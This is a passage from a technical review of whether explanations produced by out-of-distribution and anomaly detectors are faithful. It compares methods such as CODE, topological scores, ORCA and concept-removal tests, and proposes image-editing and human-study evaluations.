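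They also tested whether detectors respond consistently to graded changes. They applied increasing amounts of noise, blur, darkening or rotation to ID images and recorded the average confidence at each level. A rank correlation of 1 means that confidence falls every time the change gets stronger. The table gives averages over several ID sets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

| Detector | Near-OOD, AUROC | Far-OOD, AUROC | Correlation with graded changes |
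|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 86.9% | 92.4% | 0.63 |
| ViM | 84.4% | 93.1% | 0.69 |
| MSP | 81.9% | 87.9% | 0.54 |
| CODE, four patterns | 80.0% | 86.8% | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | 71.0% | 87.7% | 0.20 |

CODE had the highest correlation of the 14 detectors tested, but it was slightly worse than MSP at detecting OOD images and much worse than KNN and ViM. Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so a drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 and then 0.88 gets the same score as a drop from 0.90 to 0.5 and then 0.1. Rotation is also a questionable measure of unfamiliarity, since some digits look much the same upside down. Every detector's confidence rose again at certain angles.

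The graded test evaluates only the score. To test the explanation in the same way, one could gradually cover the bird's beak and check whether the "beak" pattern weakens while the others stay the same.

### What a person can learn from a topological score

Gebhart and colleagues argue that the persistent subgraphs of an activation graph, which contain its long-lived connected pieces, reflect the meaning of the network's task. They trained a support vector machine to recognise an image's class from these subgraphs alone. In four tests on images of digits and clothes, it classified 80.0% to 89.3% correctly. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the network's in three tests and about eight points lower in the fourth. It also recovered the true class of 70.3% to 83.4% of adversarial images.

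The subgraphs clearly contain information about the class, but some of it may come directly from the image. The graph includes the input pixels, and an edge from a pixel has a larger weight when that pixel is bright. A subgraph may therefore partly record the outline of the digit. Leaving out the edges from the pixels would show how much the deeper connections contribute.

A classifier's success also does not show that a person could interpret the subgraphs. Gebhart and colleagues suggest tracing each subgraph back to input features, which could produce a picture people understand, but they did not test this with people. Switching off the units in a subgraph and measuring the effect on the network's output would show whether the network relies on those units.

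Topological Uncertainty discards even more information, because it keeps only the sorted weights of the spanning tree. If the average weights for a class are 3, 2 and 1, and a new image's weights are 12, 0.8 and 0.5, the first difference accounts for 98% of the squared distance. The layer and the unusually large weight are easy to find, and this explanation is exact. But it shows only that one connection was much stronger than the strongest connection usually is. The class average does not record which connection is usually the strongest, and the units have no labels describing what they represent.

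### Concepts inside the score

One way to make an explanation more faithful is to compute the score from the same concepts that the user sees. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, do this in ORCA, a method for detecting wrong answers on known classes. It describes each class by K visual concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel, and uses CLIP to measure how well every concept matches the image. It then takes the K best matches from all classes:

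confidence = (number of the K best matches that belong to the predicted class) / K

If K is 4 and the best matches are three camel concepts and one giraffe concept, the answer is "camel" with a confidence of 0.75. Another version gives higher-ranked matches more weight, so the confidence in "camel" is 0.66 if the giraffe concept ranks first and 0.86 if it ranks last.

On ImageNet, the simple version accepted 69.2% of wrong answers at a threshold that kept 95% of right ones, compared with 71.3% when the researchers averaged the concept scores and applied MSP. Both had an AUROC of 80.8%. On CIFAR-10, ORCA's AUROC was lower, at 87.3% against 89.3%. (These results are for the version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer.)

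The giraffe concept lowers ORCA's confidence, so the explanation correctly describes the last step of the calculation. It is less clear why CLIP matched that concept. CLIP might match "humps on back" to a desert background, in which case removing the humps would hardly change the score. The method also needs a test on new classes, since an unfamiliar animal might match only camel concepts and get full confidence.

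*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) scores an image by its distance to counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the image that the classifier assigns to another class. The detector also shows these counterfactuals to the user as the explanation, so the explanation is directly related to the score. However, the changes that move an image into another class are not necessarily the ones that would make it in-distribution.

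### Explaining something the network has never learned

Concept-based explanations may be least accurate on unfamiliar images, which are the ones people most need explained. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites features as a few active concepts, and a vision-language model to check whether the most active concepts match the image. They matched less often for OOD images than for ID images, under both semantic and covariate shift. This difference may help detection, but it also means that the explanation of an OOD image is more likely to list concepts that aren't in the image.

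Missing concepts can also be informative. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) presents medical images that a network confidently assigned to a class even though the usual concepts for that class were almost inactive. An expert confirmed that one OOD example lacked the clinical features seen in typical images. The paper selected these examples because their concept activity was low. They therefore show that the explanation can make sense, but not how often it does.

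Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, studied how two ImageNet networks represent microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian form of decorative art, neither of which is an ImageNet class. For each concept, they averaged the network's activity patterns for 100 images and measured how much individual images differed from that average. Rangoli and microscopy images varied much more than cats, dogs or cars. The five most common predictions covered 37% to 63% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 89% to 99% of the familiar ones.

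An explanation in terms of known classes could therefore compare one rangoli to one object and the next to something unrelated. Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative, and the rangoli images may just be more varied. Comparing them with equally varied pictures of known classes would help to test this.

### Removing the named object

The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove what the explanation highlights and recompute the score. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for sound recordings, replacing the highlighted part with normal content. If the anomaly score hardly changes, the highlighted part was not the reason for it.

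D'Amicantonio and Bondarev developed a more careful version for video. One network describes each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. They then remove part of the graph, and another network regenerates the video's features. Removing the chains that lead to outcomes lowered the AUC of six detectors by 4.23 to 6.78 points. Removing the same number of random nodes changed the AUC by at most 1.45 points, even though it changed the features about as much as removing the chains did. Regenerating the features without removing anything changed the AUC by at most 0.30 points.

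Their other experiments show that such a test can easily mislead. When they also trained the generator to exaggerate the effect of removing the chains, the removal reduced performance clearly more than a random one for only one of the six detectors. The graphs are also uncertain, because different vision-language models agreed poorly on the connections in the same video. The test shows that the detectors depend on the removed content, but the names given to that content may still be wrong.

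For images, blacking out the named object would be a poor test, because a black patch is itself unfamiliar and could raise the OOD score. An image editor should fill the gap with a plausible background instead. A fair comparison needs several edits of each flagged image:

1. Remove the named object.
2. Remove another object of similar size.
3. Erase the named object and paint it back in, to measure the effect of editing.
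4. Replace the named object with a familiar one, which keeps the number of objects the same.
5. Change the named object's colour but not its kind.

Suppose a detector gives an image a suspicion score of 0.90 and names one object as the reason. Removing that object lowers the score to 0.40, while repainting it lowers the score only to 0.88 and removing a different object only to 0.85. These results support the explanation. If changing only the object's colour also lowered the score to 0.40, the object's name would be an incomplete reason. An image may also contain two odd objects that are each enough to trigger the detector, so researchers should remove them separately and together. If the reason is a combination, such as a runner on a motorway, removing the runner or changing the motorway to a track should lower the score.

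The final test should involve people. One group would see a flagged image with its explanation, and another would see only the image. Both groups would then predict whether the detector will flag an edited version of the image. If the explanation does not improve these predictions, it has not helped people understand the detector, even if it sounds convincing.
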